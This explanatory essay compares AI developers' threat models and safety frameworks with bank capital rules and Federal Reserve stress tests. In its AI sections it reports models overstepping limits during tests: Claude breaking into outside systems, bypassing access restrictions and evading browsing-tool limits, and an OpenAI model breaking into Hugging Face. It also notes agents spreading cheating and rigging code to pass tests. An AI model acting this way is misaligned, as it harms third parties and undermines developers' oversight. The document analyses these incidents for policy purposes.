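The oldest reason for the similarity is that later developers could copy the early frameworks. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published one that September. Most of OpenAI's dates from that December, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). By August 2024, METR had three policies to compare and already found the now familiar list of biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication and automated AI research. Companies that wrote theirs later could work from these and from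 example drafts, mentioned in METR's *Published company policies*, that METR calls illustrative only. SaferAI contributed to G42's framework, which it later scored. None of this proves copying, because two companies that thought hard about the same technology might also produce similar lists.

The Frontier Model Forum is a more direct channel. Anthropic has said that conversations held through the Forum helped it choose its priority risks, and OpenAI lists the Forum among its sources of feedback, according to the Future of Life Institute. Google DeepMind says it draws on information from industry forums when setting its thresholds. The Forum's joint reports on cyber risk and capability assessments also give all six members the same advice on how to write a threat model and turn it into a test. The advice is useful, but if it leaves out a pathway to harm, all six companies receive the same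 incomplete advice.

Developers also consult the same few outsiders and read the same literature. xAI developed its five steps with SecureBio (a biosecurity organisation), RAND (a think tank), the US standards agency NIST and a consortium of engineering biologists. Google DeepMind takes its security levels from RAND. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the groups that will assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. METR had already assessed four companies in its pilot, and Anthropic's 2025 risk report includes an Apollo Research evaluation.

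Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into real systems belonging to other organisations. All four happened in tests built by the same partner. Claude was told in the prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet. Engineers would call this a common-cause failure, because one fault affected several models. Those models all came from one developer, but the fault could have affected other developers too if they had used the same tests.

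Staff who change employers presumably take their threat models with them, though how much this adds to the overlap between developers is unknown. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so the company evidently expects people to move between assessors and developers.

### Errors that language models share

Using language models to help write threat models is a newer source of similarity between them. Developers don't publish how much AI contributes to drafting their threat models, but they use it elsewhere in safety work, and it misses things. In July 2026, Anthropic used an AI agent to search for tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. The search missed a set of transcripts that staff found in August while preparing material for METR, and one of them contained the fourth break-in. Anthropic then widened the search to about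 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a simpler scan had flagged.

If several developers ask similar AI models what could go wrong, they may all get the same incomplete answer. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a general form of this idea, the component-sharing hypothesis. It holds that decision-makers who share components, such as training data or a model, will produce more uniform outcomes, so that the same people get rejected everywhere. In the paper's experiments, sharing training data reliably made outcomes more uniform, but sharing an underlying model had mixed effects.

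Later measurements suggest that separately built models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, wrong answers picked at random would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, even after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. It also found that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves, which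 is a problem for a developer that has one AI check another's threat model.

How far this carries over to threat models is uncertain. The 60% is the chance that two models give the same answer when both are wrong, whereas two models jointly miss a pathway whenever both leave it out, whatever else they list. Exam questions also have a fixed set of answers, unlike the question of how a system could cause harm. The programs written by AI agents, many of which contained the same geometry error, are perhaps more relevant evidence. Developers who use AI for threat modeling can't assume that switching to another company's model gives them an independent second opinion.

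### Has there been a joint miss?

All this makes joint misses likely without showing that one has happened. A reasonable test for a past joint miss has three conditions:

- the harm occurred, or somebody demonstrated it
- developers could have foreseen it
- no framework in force at the time named it

A workable rule is that a framework names a pathway if evaluators who built their tests from one of its entries would have looked for that pathway. If the heading "loss of control" counted as naming everything an AI might do wrong, joint misses would be almost impossible, but if a framework had to describe the exact steps, nearly every accident would count as a joint miss.

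**Chatbots that worsen mental crises.** By 2025 families were suing OpenAI and other companies, alleging that chatbots had encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing wave of such claims. Courts have yet to settle how far the chatbots were to blame. The risk was foreseeable by 2025, since a mother in Florida had sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 over her son's suicide. Yet none of the risk areas that METR and the Future of Life Institute list for late 2025 covers it. Google DeepMind's "harmful manipulation" comes closest, but the company classes it as misuse, and in these cases nobody was misusing the chatbot to hurt someone else.

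This candidate comes closest to passing. The main objection is that developers chose to leave it out of scope. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, and a company can handle smaller harms through product rules that its framework doesn't mention. But individual deaths can add up. If a chatbot had 500 million users and contributed to one extra death a year per 100,000 users (both figures are invented), that would be 5,000 deaths a year, well within OpenAI's definition of severe. OpenAI and Meta also use much the same criteria for including a risk, among them that the harm be new and either instantaneous or irremediable. These criteria favour sudden disasters over harm that builds up one user at a time, so both companies will tend to exclude the same risks.

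**Models that act on real websites during tests.** Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

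By October this was easy to foresee, because Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) had reported in July that models from both Anthropic and OpenAI had reached real systems during safety tests. But it fails the third condition if "loss of control" or "sabotage" counts as naming it, because by June all five companies with frameworks listed one or the other. Under the stricter rule the answer is less clear, because tests for sabotage are designed to detect a model that works against its developers and may not detect one that submits a form to finish its task.

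The break-ins earlier in the year are a better candidate for a shared blind spot, because the harm was more serious and fewer companies listed loss of control in January, when the first break-in happened. METR describes the usual cyber threat model as AI that enables malicious people to attack. In these cases no malicious person was involved, and the test itself led to the harm. But Google DeepMind and xAI had already listed misalignment or loss of control, so it is hard to argue that nobody had named the danger.

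One of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI's part in this looks more like a wrong estimate than a blind spot. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every run in which models used tools. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed the gap to underestimating what the model could do. So OpenAI had considered that models might misbehave internally, but had misjudged which activities were riskiest. Its remedy applies to all training and evaluation with tools on its more capable models, and includes monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI also concluded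 that it needed an approach that extends beyond its current framework.

An AI agent that sees a teammate get away with cheating on a task might start cheating too, and pass the habit on to the other agents it works with.

No framework in the comparisons has an entry that would obviously have led evaluators to test for this pathway, so the candidate meets one of the three conditions. For now, it fails the other two. Cheating is a behaviour and not yet a harm, and how it would lead to one is still conjecture. Developers have known about cheating for years, but it is unclear whether they should have foreseen its spread. Some had explicitly excluded cheating from their analyses. For example, Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk (2025) placed test-hardcoding, where a model rigs its code to pass a test, outside its scope. Vaid's paper appeared on 23 November 2026, so it is mainly useful for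 checking future frameworks. If frameworks revised in 2027 still omit the pathway and somebody has by then connected it to a serious harm, it will meet all three conditions.

### Agreement because the risks are grave

Developers may agree simply because they are right. On this view, biological weapons and cyberattacks are on nearly every list because they are the most likely ways for AI to do enormous damage. Any competent team would then include them, so the overlap doesn't necessarily mean that developers copied one another.

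Developers had been listing cyberattacks as a risk since 2023, and events in 2026 support that choice. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute, and by August OpenAI thought its Astra model might have reached the highest cyber threshold in the company's framework. A company that had left cyberattacks out of its threat model for the sake of variety would have made a bad mistake.

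The seriousness of the risks explains less well why companies that leave one out so seldom give a reason, or why Anthropic and OpenAI both added manipulation to the documents they wrote for regulators but not to their own frameworks. It also explains the choice of risk categories better than the scenarios within them. Every major developer correctly listed cyberattacks, yet two of them still had models break into other organisations' systems during tests. If regulators required a common list of grave risks, developers' threat models would lose little variety, because most of the list is already shared. Requiring common scenarios for each risk could reduce variety much more, but nobody outside the companies can say how much, because so few of the existing scenarios are public.

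## Bank capital: internal risk models against standard formulas

Bank regulators have tried both common methods and separate ones. In 1988 they set a fixed risk level for each kind of asset, which every international bank had to use. They later let large banks use their own models, and in 2017 they agreed to limit how far a bank's own risk estimate could fall below the standard one. Regulators can also inspect the models and give many banks the same exercise, so they know far more about why banks' assessments differ than outsiders know about AI developers' threat models.

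### What a capital ratio measures

A bank lends money that it has mostly borrowed, from depositors and others. The rest is its capital, which comes from shareholders and absorbs losses first. Regulators want more capital behind riskier assets, so they multiply the value of each asset by a percentage, its risk weight, and add up the results to get the bank's risk-weighted assets. A €100 million loan with a weight of 50% counts as €50 million, and at the basic requirement of 8% the bank needs €4 million of capital for it. Investors judge a bank's strength partly by its capital ratio:

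capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

A bank with €10 million of capital and €100 million of risk-weighted assets has a capital ratio of 10%. If a new risk model cuts the risk-weighted assets to €80 million, the ratio rises to 12.5%, though the bank's loans and capital haven't changed.

### From fixed weights to internal models

International capital rules come from the Basel Committee, a body of bank supervisors from the major economies. Its 1988 Accord sorted assets into a few categories with fixed weights. A loan to a company had a weight of 100%, whether the borrower was a multinational or a struggling restaurant. The Committee conceded in a later discussion paper, *The regulatory framework* (2013), that the resulting capital ratios were easy to compare but that one could easily question what the comparison meant.

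The 1988 Accord originally covered only the risk that borrowers would fail to repay. The Committee added capital requirements for trading losses in 1996, and for fraud and other operational failures in the Basel II agreement of 2004. It had left these risks out knowingly, so they were not blind spots, but until the additions every bank that relied on the Accord had the same gaps. Banks also learned to lower their requirements without lowering their risk, for example by moving loans off their balance sheets.

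The Committee first accepted internal models in 1996, for trading losses, and Basel II extended them to loans. With its supervisor's approval, a bank could estimate each borrower's probability of default within a year, the share of the loan it would then lose, and the amount the borrower would owe at that point. Multiplying the three gives an expected loss, much as in the hospital fraud example. A formula common to all banks turns the estimates into a risk weight. So even with internal models, regulators decide which risks count and how to combine the estimates, and banks supply the numbers. AI developers who write their own threat models have much more freedom than these banks.

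The Committee foresaw that banks might skew their models so they could hold less capital, so it required them to use the same estimates in their own risk management, where errors would cost them money.

Banks entered the 2008 financial crisis with too little capital, some of it of poor quality. The Basel III reforms of 2010 raised the requirements and added a leverage ratio, which divides capital by assets without weighting them for risk. The ratio is crude, but a bank cannot raise it by changing its risk models. By 2013 a large bank might have hundreds of these models, and the Basel Committee worried that investors and even some banks' own directors did not understand the results. Some studies had found that simpler measures were better than risk-based ones at identifying the banks that failed or needed rescue.

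The Committee's 2013 paper describes a conflict between the aims of risk sensitivity (more capital for more risk), simplicity and comparability. Under its definition of perfect comparability, two banks with identical portfolios must arrive at the same risk-weighted assets, and if their risks differ, their figures must differ in proportion. The Committee then asked whether such comparability was compatible with good risk management, since two well-run banks might use entirely different models for the same portfolio.

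### Different banks, identical assets

One bank may report a lower average risk weight than another because its assets are safer, because its supervisor is more lenient, or because its model gives lower risk estimates for the same assets. Investors could not use published figures to tell these causes apart. In 2013 the Basel Committee tried to separate them by asking banks to assess the same assets.

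For loans, the Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) used data from more than 100 major banks. Most of the variation in their average risk weights came from differences in their assets, which the rules are meant to allow. To examine the rest, 32 banks estimated the risk of a common set of governments, banks and companies. They ranked the borrowers in much the same order but disagreed about the level of risk, much as the teams that analysed the ammonia plant did with accidents.

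These differences could move an outlying bank's capital ratio from a benchmark of 10% to 8% or 12%, although most banks fell within a narrower range. A bank with capital of 10 would have risk-weighted assets of 83 at a 12% ratio and 125 at an 8% ratio, so the most lenient bank counted about a third less risk than the strictest.

Supervisors multiply the output of a bank's trading model by a safety factor of at least 3, and higher for some banks. In two exercises on trading, the Committee calculated how much banks' capital requirements varied for the same diversified portfolios, and how much they would have varied if every supervisor had used a factor of 3.

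| | January 2013 | December 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | 15 | 17 |
| Standard deviation, as a share of the average requirement | 31% | 24–26%* |
| The same, with a factor of 3 for every bank | 23% | 26–30%* |

*Simpler portfolio first, then the one that included complex products.

The Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) attributes about a quarter of the variation in the earlier exercise to supervisors' multipliers. Other supervisory decisions, such as a ban on some modelling options, added to the variation. By December the multipliers explained none of the variation, and equalising them slightly widened the spread, presumably because some supervisors had given higher multipliers to banks with more lenient models.

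The Basel Committee's December report, *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), attributes the vast majority of the variation to banks' modelling choices. Required capital ranged from €8.6 million to €18.5 million for the simpler portfolio, and from €6.3 million to €19.7 million for the one that included complex products. With complex products included, the strictest bank would therefore have needed about three times as much capital as the most lenient one. The Committee also recalculated one of the main risk measures using the same length of price history and the same methods for scaling daily losses and calculating extreme losses for every bank. This removed only about a third of the variation. The rest came from differences in the past profits and losses that banks calculated for the same positions.

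A spread of this kind isn't necessarily a fault. The Committee did not try to judge which banks were right, and it considered some diversity desirable because identical models could make the financial system less stable. Every bank may also have made its estimates in good faith, with the lenient ones using different assumptions. To show that banks underestimated risk to save capital, researchers had to show that the errors varied with the banks' interests.

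### Evidence that banks shaded their estimates

Germany's introduction of Basel II in 2007 created something close to an experiment. Supervisors approved internal models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a large bank's own risk estimates affected the capital it had to hold for some loans but not for others. The same firm could have a loan of the first kind from one bank and a loan of the second kind from another. Both banks estimated the probability that the firm would default within a year, but only the first could reduce its capital requirement by choosing a low figure.

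Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared such estimates in the German central bank's loan data up to 2012. For the same firm in the same year, estimates were 22–29% lower where they determined capital requirements. Raising the median estimate of 0.38% by 22–29% would raise the capital requirement by 12.5–17.5%. Loans with lower estimates had similar or higher losses. Banks also charged similar or higher interest rates on them, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk.

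*The limits of model-based regulation*, by Behn, Haselmann and Vig, also compared the banks' predicted default rates with actual defaults. An earlier version of the paper estimated that the predictions were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low. By its rough calculation, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%, if the requirement had reflected actual defaults. A recession alone is an unlikely explanation, because the predictions were too low in every year, including the recovery, and estimates for the large banks' other loans did not show the same bias. The underestimation was also worse at banks that were short of capital and where the rules gave banks more discretion.

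When banks moved existing loans to internal models, the risk estimates did not change significantly, so banks do not seem to have gone back and lowered them. The models understated risk more for loans that banks made after the reform. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. A bank that follows its model honestly can still end up with too little capital if it has a reason to seek out borrowers whose risk the model understates.

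American data suggest the same. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared the risk estimates that 15 banks reported to regulators between 2010 and 2013 for 14,870 syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly. It measured each bank's estimate against the median for the same loan. Banks with less capital reported less risk. A poorly capitalised bank's estimate of the probability of default could be up to one percentage point lower than a well capitalised bank's, enough to change the risk-weighted assets for a typical loan by 33%.

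Plosser and Santos still found a link between low capital and low risk estimates after allowing for lasting differences between banks, such as some being bolder than others. The link was stronger for large loans, where shading estimates down saves more capital, and for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less. Low-capital banks' estimates also did less to explain the interest rates on the loans, so they seem to have contained less information. The sample includes some banks whose estimates did not yet determine their capital requirements, a weakness that would tend to hide shading more than create it.

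The American study could only detect differences between banks, so it would have missed a bias that all fifteen shared. The German study could detect a shared bias because it had a record of which firms defaulted.

Despite both results, the models can still help identify riskier borrowers, even when their estimates are too low. According to Investment Executive, the Committee's 2016 follow-up found a "reasonable relationship" between estimated and actual default rates at 35 large banks, and a weaker one for the size of the losses.

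### Where standard weights go wrong

Standard risk weights remove a bank's opportunity to understate its risks, but they give every bank that uses them the same incentive to buy assets that need little capital for the income they earn. If two assets earn the same income and one needs only 40% as much capital, the one that needs less earns two and a half times as much on each euro of capital.

Mortgages before 2008 are the best-known case. A bank with €100 million of ordinary home loans, at a weight of 50%, needed €4 million of capital. Under American rules from 2001, securities backed by similar loans had a weight of 20% if they had one of the two highest credit ratings, so €100 million of them needed €1.6 million of capital. Behn and colleagues cite an argument by the economist Viral Acharya that low weights attracted so much investment into mortgage securities that they became a danger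 to the whole financial system. When house prices fell, the ratings proved far too optimistic, and many banks lost money on the same assets at once.

The Committee notes that both banks and rating agencies had underestimated the risk of some of these securities, so banks relying on their own models might have bought them too. It would therefore be unfair to blame only the weights.

Government debt is a clearer example. The 1988 Accord gave a weight of zero to the debt of most rich countries' governments, and EU banks can still use zero for euro-area governments' debt in euros. In 2012 private holders of Greek government bonds had to accept a loss of more than half their face value. The standard weight had required no capital against those bonds, so every bank that used it made the same error. Internal models offered no obvious remedy. In the Committee's exercise with 32 banks, estimates varied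 more for governments than for companies or banks, partly because governments default too rarely to provide much data.

Banks also argued that crude weights would waste information. The French bank BNP Paribas replied to the Committee in *The regulatory framework* (2013), asking it to correct questionable sources of variation without losing risk sensitivity. The bank listed supervisors' practices, inconsistent implementation within banks, and accounting standards as the main sources of unequal treatment, but not shading. Still, its argument for risk sensitivity has some force, because when a sound company and a weak one need the same capital, a bank can charge the weak one more interest without setting aside more capital.

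Standard weights may also discourage banks from investing in risk measurement. Basel II offered capital savings partly to encourage banks to build better risk systems. The Committee accepted that a floor under the models' results might weaken that incentive, but said banks would still need models to set prices and manage risks. This seems right for loans, since a bank that misjudges its borrowers loses its own money.

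### The output floor

In December 2017 the Committee settled on a compromise. Banks may still use internal models, but their total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard formulas give:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of (internal result) and (0.725 × standard result)

Suppose the standard formulas give risk-weighted assets of 100. The floor is 72.5% of that figure, so a bank whose own models give 50 must count 72.5. At 8%, it needs capital of 5.8 instead of 4. A bank whose models give 80 counts 80. The floor limits how much a bank can gain by understating its risk. A bank whose honest estimate is 90 can still gain by reporting 72.5, but it has no reason to go lower.

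The Committee also abolished internal models for operational risk and restricted them for loans to large companies and banks, where defaults are too rare for reliable estimates.

The floor applies to the bank's total, so a low figure for mortgages can go uncorrected if the figures for other assets are high enough. The floor also reproduces the standard formulas' mistakes. For example, it adds nothing for a government bond with a risk weight of zero, since 72.5% of zero is zero. A bank whose own model shows a risk in that bond can count it, but only by voluntarily accepting a higher capital requirement.

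A floor doesn't always make banks easier to compare. Suppose two banks' models give 50 and 70, and the standard formulas give 100 for both. With a floor at 72.5% of the standard result, both banks report 72.5, and a reader can't see that their models gave different results. *Time to Go Beyond RWA Variability for IRB Banks*, a staff paper from the European Banking Authority, treats giving unequal risks the same weight as an error, just as much as giving equal risks different weights.

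A floor also has to be independent of the models it constrains. In the December 2013 exercise, ten banks calculated an existing floor for a complex type of credit trading. The calculation used the banks' own estimates of default and loss, and its results varied more than those of the models it was supposed to limit.

Countries have introduced the 2017 agreement at different speeds, and Grant Thornton's *The tower of Basel III* describes the result as fragmented. The European Union began in January 2025 with a floor of 50%, which rose to 55% in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030. The United Kingdom's rules are due to start on 1 January 2027 and to reach the full floor in 2030 as well. American regulators proposed a version in 2023 and, after strong opposition from banks, announced in 2024 that they would rewrite it. But a 2010 US law already holds large banks to at least the standard requirement,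 which amounts to a floor of 100%. So in December 2026, a bank whose models give 50 where the standard formulas give 100 would count 55 in the EU, 50 in the UK and 100 in the US. The standard formulas also differ between countries, which makes the figures even harder to compare.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers have a similar incentive to understate risk. A developer that concludes its model is below a danger threshold avoids delay and expensive safeguards, much as a bank with a low risk estimate can hold less capital. The German evidence suggests that this incentive could distort results without anyone falsifying a test. Evaluators might stop looking for better prompts once a score is reassuringly low, or choose the more convenient of two expert estimates. The American evidence suggests watching developers most closely when a high result would hurt them most, such as just before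 a release they can't easily postpone.

Regulators could borrow the identical-portfolio exercise fairly directly by having several developers or outside evaluators assess the same AI model. Differences in the results would have to come from method or chance. The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025 were a small step towards such an exercise. Plosser and Santos warn, however, that formal comparisons may lead banks to report what they expect other banks to report. Evaluators who knew that a regulator would question outliers might do the same, and their results would converge without becoming more accurate.

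Thousands of firms fail to repay their loans every year, so a bank's supervisor can eventually check whether a 1% estimate of default risk was too low. AI developers have no such record for catastrophes. Government debt is probably the closest parallel in banking, since the losses are rare and large. Experience with it doesn't clearly favor either internal models or standard formulas, because banks' own estimates varied widely and the standard risk weight of zero was badly wrong for Greece.

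Banks also measure all their risks in money, so a 72.5% floor on the total makes sense. A developer's safety framework produces separate judgements about biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which can't be added into a total. A floor for AI threat models would have to take another form, such as a minimum set of harm pathways that every developer must examine.

The Committee's answer to the worry about measurement carries over least well to AI. Banks keep their internal models even when a capital floor applies, because bad loans cost them money. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to steal from a hospital, the hospital bears most of the loss, so the chatbot's developer has less reason of its own to look for dangers the regulator has not listed.

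## Bank stress tests, insurers' models and the danger of one shared model

Every year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, invents a severe recession and uses its own models to estimate how much capital each large bank would have left after it. All the banks face the same scenario and models, and the result helps determine how much capital each must hold. Few regulators have gone further towards a common threat model. For years the Fed kept much of the detail secret, partly because it feared that banks would copy its models and stop noticing the risks those models missed.

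### Bernanke's case for confidentiality

The Fed ran the first such test in 2009, during the financial crisis. It had no time to build independent models, so supervisors started from the banks' own loss estimates and adjusted them. Ten of the 19 banks had to raise a total of $75 billion in capital. By 2013 the Fed had more than 40 models of its own and data on over 350 million household loans. In *Stress Testing Banks*, a speech he gave as Fed chairman, Bernanke (2013) said the common scenario let supervisors pick out banks with unusual results and see how one shock would affect the whole system. People claim much the same advantages for common threat models.

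Bankers complained that the models were a black box. Bernanke agreed that banks should understand them in general terms, but defended the decision not to publish the full specifications:

1. A bank that knows the supervisor's models can pass the test more easily by adopting them.
2. Once it has adopted them, it gains less from maintaining its own.
3. Every model has blind spots.
4. Banks that all use the same models have the same blind spots.

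Therefore publication risks a "model monoculture", in which a single flaw could make every bank fail.

Bernanke also valued disagreement between the Fed's models and the banks' own. If the Fed's model projects losses of 5% on a bank's property loans and the bank's model projects 8%, somebody has to explain the gap. If the bank has copied the Fed's model, both project 5% and there is no gap to make anyone check the figure.

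Confidentiality protects only the banks' own analysis, however. Til Schuermann, a former New York Fed economist who had become a consultant, argued in 2013 that the Fed relied too heavily on its own models and so encouraged banks to imitate them. His criticism has become more relevant since 2020, when the Fed tied capital requirements directly to the test:

stress capital buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest ratio in the test + one year's planned dividends

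A bank whose capital ratio starts at 12%, falls to 8% in the test and would fall another 0.5 points from planned dividends needs a buffer of 4.5% on top of its minimum requirement. If the Fed's models omit a danger that would lower every bank's ratio by another two percentage points, every buffer is two points too small, whether or not anyone outside the Fed has read the models. A bank with a good model of its own might notice the danger, but to cover it the bank would have to hold more capital than the law requires.

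### The dispute over publication

The Fed tried a compromise in 2019. It began publishing fuller descriptions of the models, their loss rates for groups of similar loans, and their projected losses on hypothetical loan portfolios, but it withheld the complete equations. A bank could estimate the losses the models would project on a new loan but could not calculate them exactly.

Banks wanted more, and their trade groups sued in December 2024, the same month the Fed announced it would revise the test. The Federal Reserve then proposed, in *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), to publish comprehensive documentation of the models every year. It would also invite public comment on each year's scenarios, and on any material change to the models before using it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) reports that a change would count as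 material if it moved any bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or the average by at least 0.1.

On due process, the banks argue that a model that sets a legal requirement works like a rule, and that the public normally gets to comment on a rule before an agency applies it. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, agreed that the programme had been too opaque. According to ABA Banking Journal (2025), she also complained that results varied unreasonably from year to year and that banks had no meaningful way to appeal.

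Their argument about accuracy is more relevant to blind spots. Outsiders cannot correct the errors in a secret model. Publication did lead to some corrections. PwC's *Fed stress test scenarios and SCB freeze* (2026) reports that the Fed corrected an error in its published documentation, although the model itself may not have contained the error. SIFMA (2026), a trade group for the securities industry, joined other groups in a letter that criticised the models one by one. *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026) reports that two provisions of the final framework came from public comments.

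The argument from accuracy has limits, though. The confidential models had reviewers, including a separate validation group inside the Federal Reserve and a council of outside experts. And publication doesn't guarantee that many people will review what is published. The Fed received five comments on its proposed scenarios for 2026.

Michael Barr, who worked at the Treasury when the first test took place, was the only Fed governor to vote against the proposals. His *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) gives ten objections. He expects banks to buy assets whose risk the published models underestimate, and to make their balance sheets look safer before the test. He thinks the yearly consultation will make the models slow to adapt to new products and risks. Like Bernanke, he fears that banks will put less work into their own risk management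 and that a model monoculture will develop. He adds that the decision is hard to reverse, because banks will already have seen the models.

Barr also predicts a one-way ratchet, in which banks object to whatever makes the models too strict and keep quiet about whatever makes them too lenient. This could make a model worse even if every correction were right. Suppose a model contains ten errors, each worth 0.2 percentage points of a bank's projected capital ratio. Five make the bank look too weak and five make it look too strong, so they cancel out. The bank's staff find all ten but report only the five that make it look too weak. After the Fed fixes those, the model overstates the bank's capital ratio by one percentage point. To prevent this, somebody with no stake in a lenient result would have to read the documentation as carefully as the banks do.

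Barr thought the ratchet had already started. By his account, the proposed models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion across the banks. According to the proposal, a change to the model of bank income would largely offset this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the new income model relied on the banking industry's estimates, which banks would have a reason to inflate.

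### What the Board decided

In February 2026 the Board kept the existing capital buffers in place until 2027 so that it could calculate new ones from models that reflected public comments (Federal Reserve, 2026). Barr dissented again, arguing in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Barr, 2026) that this was the stagnation he had predicted, since buffers would no longer match the banks' current risks.

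*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Board adopted the reforms on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one. The fullest account, 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes final rules close to the 2025 proposals. The public will comment every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. Banks with large trading operations will face two market shocks, and the one that produces the larger loss will count. From 2028 a bank's buffer will depend on the average of its last two results. The Fed expects the changes to cut year-to-year swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level.

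Averaging could produce a cut of that size by itself. If Rₜ is this year's result, the two-year average changes from last year by

(Rₜ − Rₜ₋₂) ÷ 2

If results vary randomly around a stable level, these changes are on average half the size of the changes in the unaveraged results. When a new danger appears in this year's test, averaging also delays half of its effect on the buffer until the following year.

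Barr was again the only governor to vote against. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the think tank Better Markets, would have the Fed stop using the test to set capital and use it instead as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses and challenging banks' assumptions. Much of the dispute comes from using one test both to set capital and to find weaknesses. Banks ought to be able to predict and challenge a test that sets a legal requirement, but a search for weaknesses works better if they can't prepare for it. FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* reports that Lisa Cook, another Fed governor, has called for exploratory scenarios. These could look for weaknesses without affecting any bank's capital requirement.

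### Shared error and shared reaction

The word "monoculture" covers two kinds of harm. The first is a shared error, in which everyone relies on the same faulty model. If the Fed's models underestimate the risk of loans on empty office buildings, every bank that relies on them holds too little capital against those loans. The loans would have gone bad whatever the banks believed. The second is a shared reaction, in which everyone responds to a model in the same way and the responses cause the loss, even if the model was right about each bank on its own.

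Suppose ten banks each hold $100 million of the same bond, and all of them follow a rule to sell a fifth of it if the price falls by 2%. If only one bank sells, its $20 million sale pushes the price down by a further 0.5%, and it loses about $0.4 million on the bonds it still holds. If all ten sell, they push the price down by a further 5%, and each loses about $4 million. The banks needed different selling rules or enough capital to avoid selling, and a better estimate of whether the bond's issuer would default would not have helped.

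We can tell the two apart by imagining that only one bank uses the model. An error would still harm that bank, but most of the harm from a shared reaction would disappear.

Bernanke's "single, common failure" is a shared error. Barr fears both shared errors and shared reactions. He warns that banks will lose the ability to identify risks for themselves, which is a concern about shared error. He also warns that banks will crowd into assets that the published models favour. This would set up a shared reaction, since a bank in trouble would find the others trying to sell the same assets. The Fed's test does not model contagion between large banks that come under stress together, and Barr wants cautious assumptions elsewhere in the models to make up for this.

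### Did the tests make banks more alike?

Falk Bräuning and José Fillat, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, studied this in 2019 with loan-level data that large American banks report to their supervisors. They found that the tested banks had become more similar in how they spread their lending across industries and regions since 2011, when the Fed began testing under the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US law passed after the crisis. Banks that did poorly in the tests tended to move towards the portfolios of banks that did well. Each bank's lending generally became more diversified, but because the banks diversified in similar ways, their combined portfolio became more concentrated.

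Other new rules and the economic recovery also affected all these banks and could explain some of the convergence. The behaviour of the banks with poor results is better evidence that the tests contributed. The study does not show that similar portfolios have led to larger losses. The banks converged while the models were still confidential. They could see which banks had done well and imitate their lending without knowing the equations, so confidentiality did not prevent crowding. Publishing the models might speed it up.

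Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala of Columbia University found something similar when they compared the Fed's published results from four rounds of tests. For banks that took part in both 2013 and 2014, projected losses in the two years were almost perfectly correlated. In the 2014 test, projected losses under different scenarios were also highly correlated, whether grouped by bank or by type of loan. An outsider could therefore have predicted much of the 2014 result from the previous year's, and Glasserman and Tangirala concluded that the tests had arguably become less informative.

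A good stress test can be predictable, since a bank that makes the same kinds of loans two years running should get similar results. The similarity between scenarios is more worrying. If every scenario is a version of the same deep recession, none of them will reveal a danger unconnected with recessions. Glasserman and Tangirala suggested more varied scenarios, which would help whether or not the Fed published its models.

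None of this evidence can show the effect of full publication, because the Fed published its documentation only in October 2025. The largest banks still have to run their own stress tests alongside the Fed's. If their loss estimates move closer to the Fed's over the next few years while their loans remain as different as before, that will support Bernanke's prediction.

### Insurers with one catastrophe model or several

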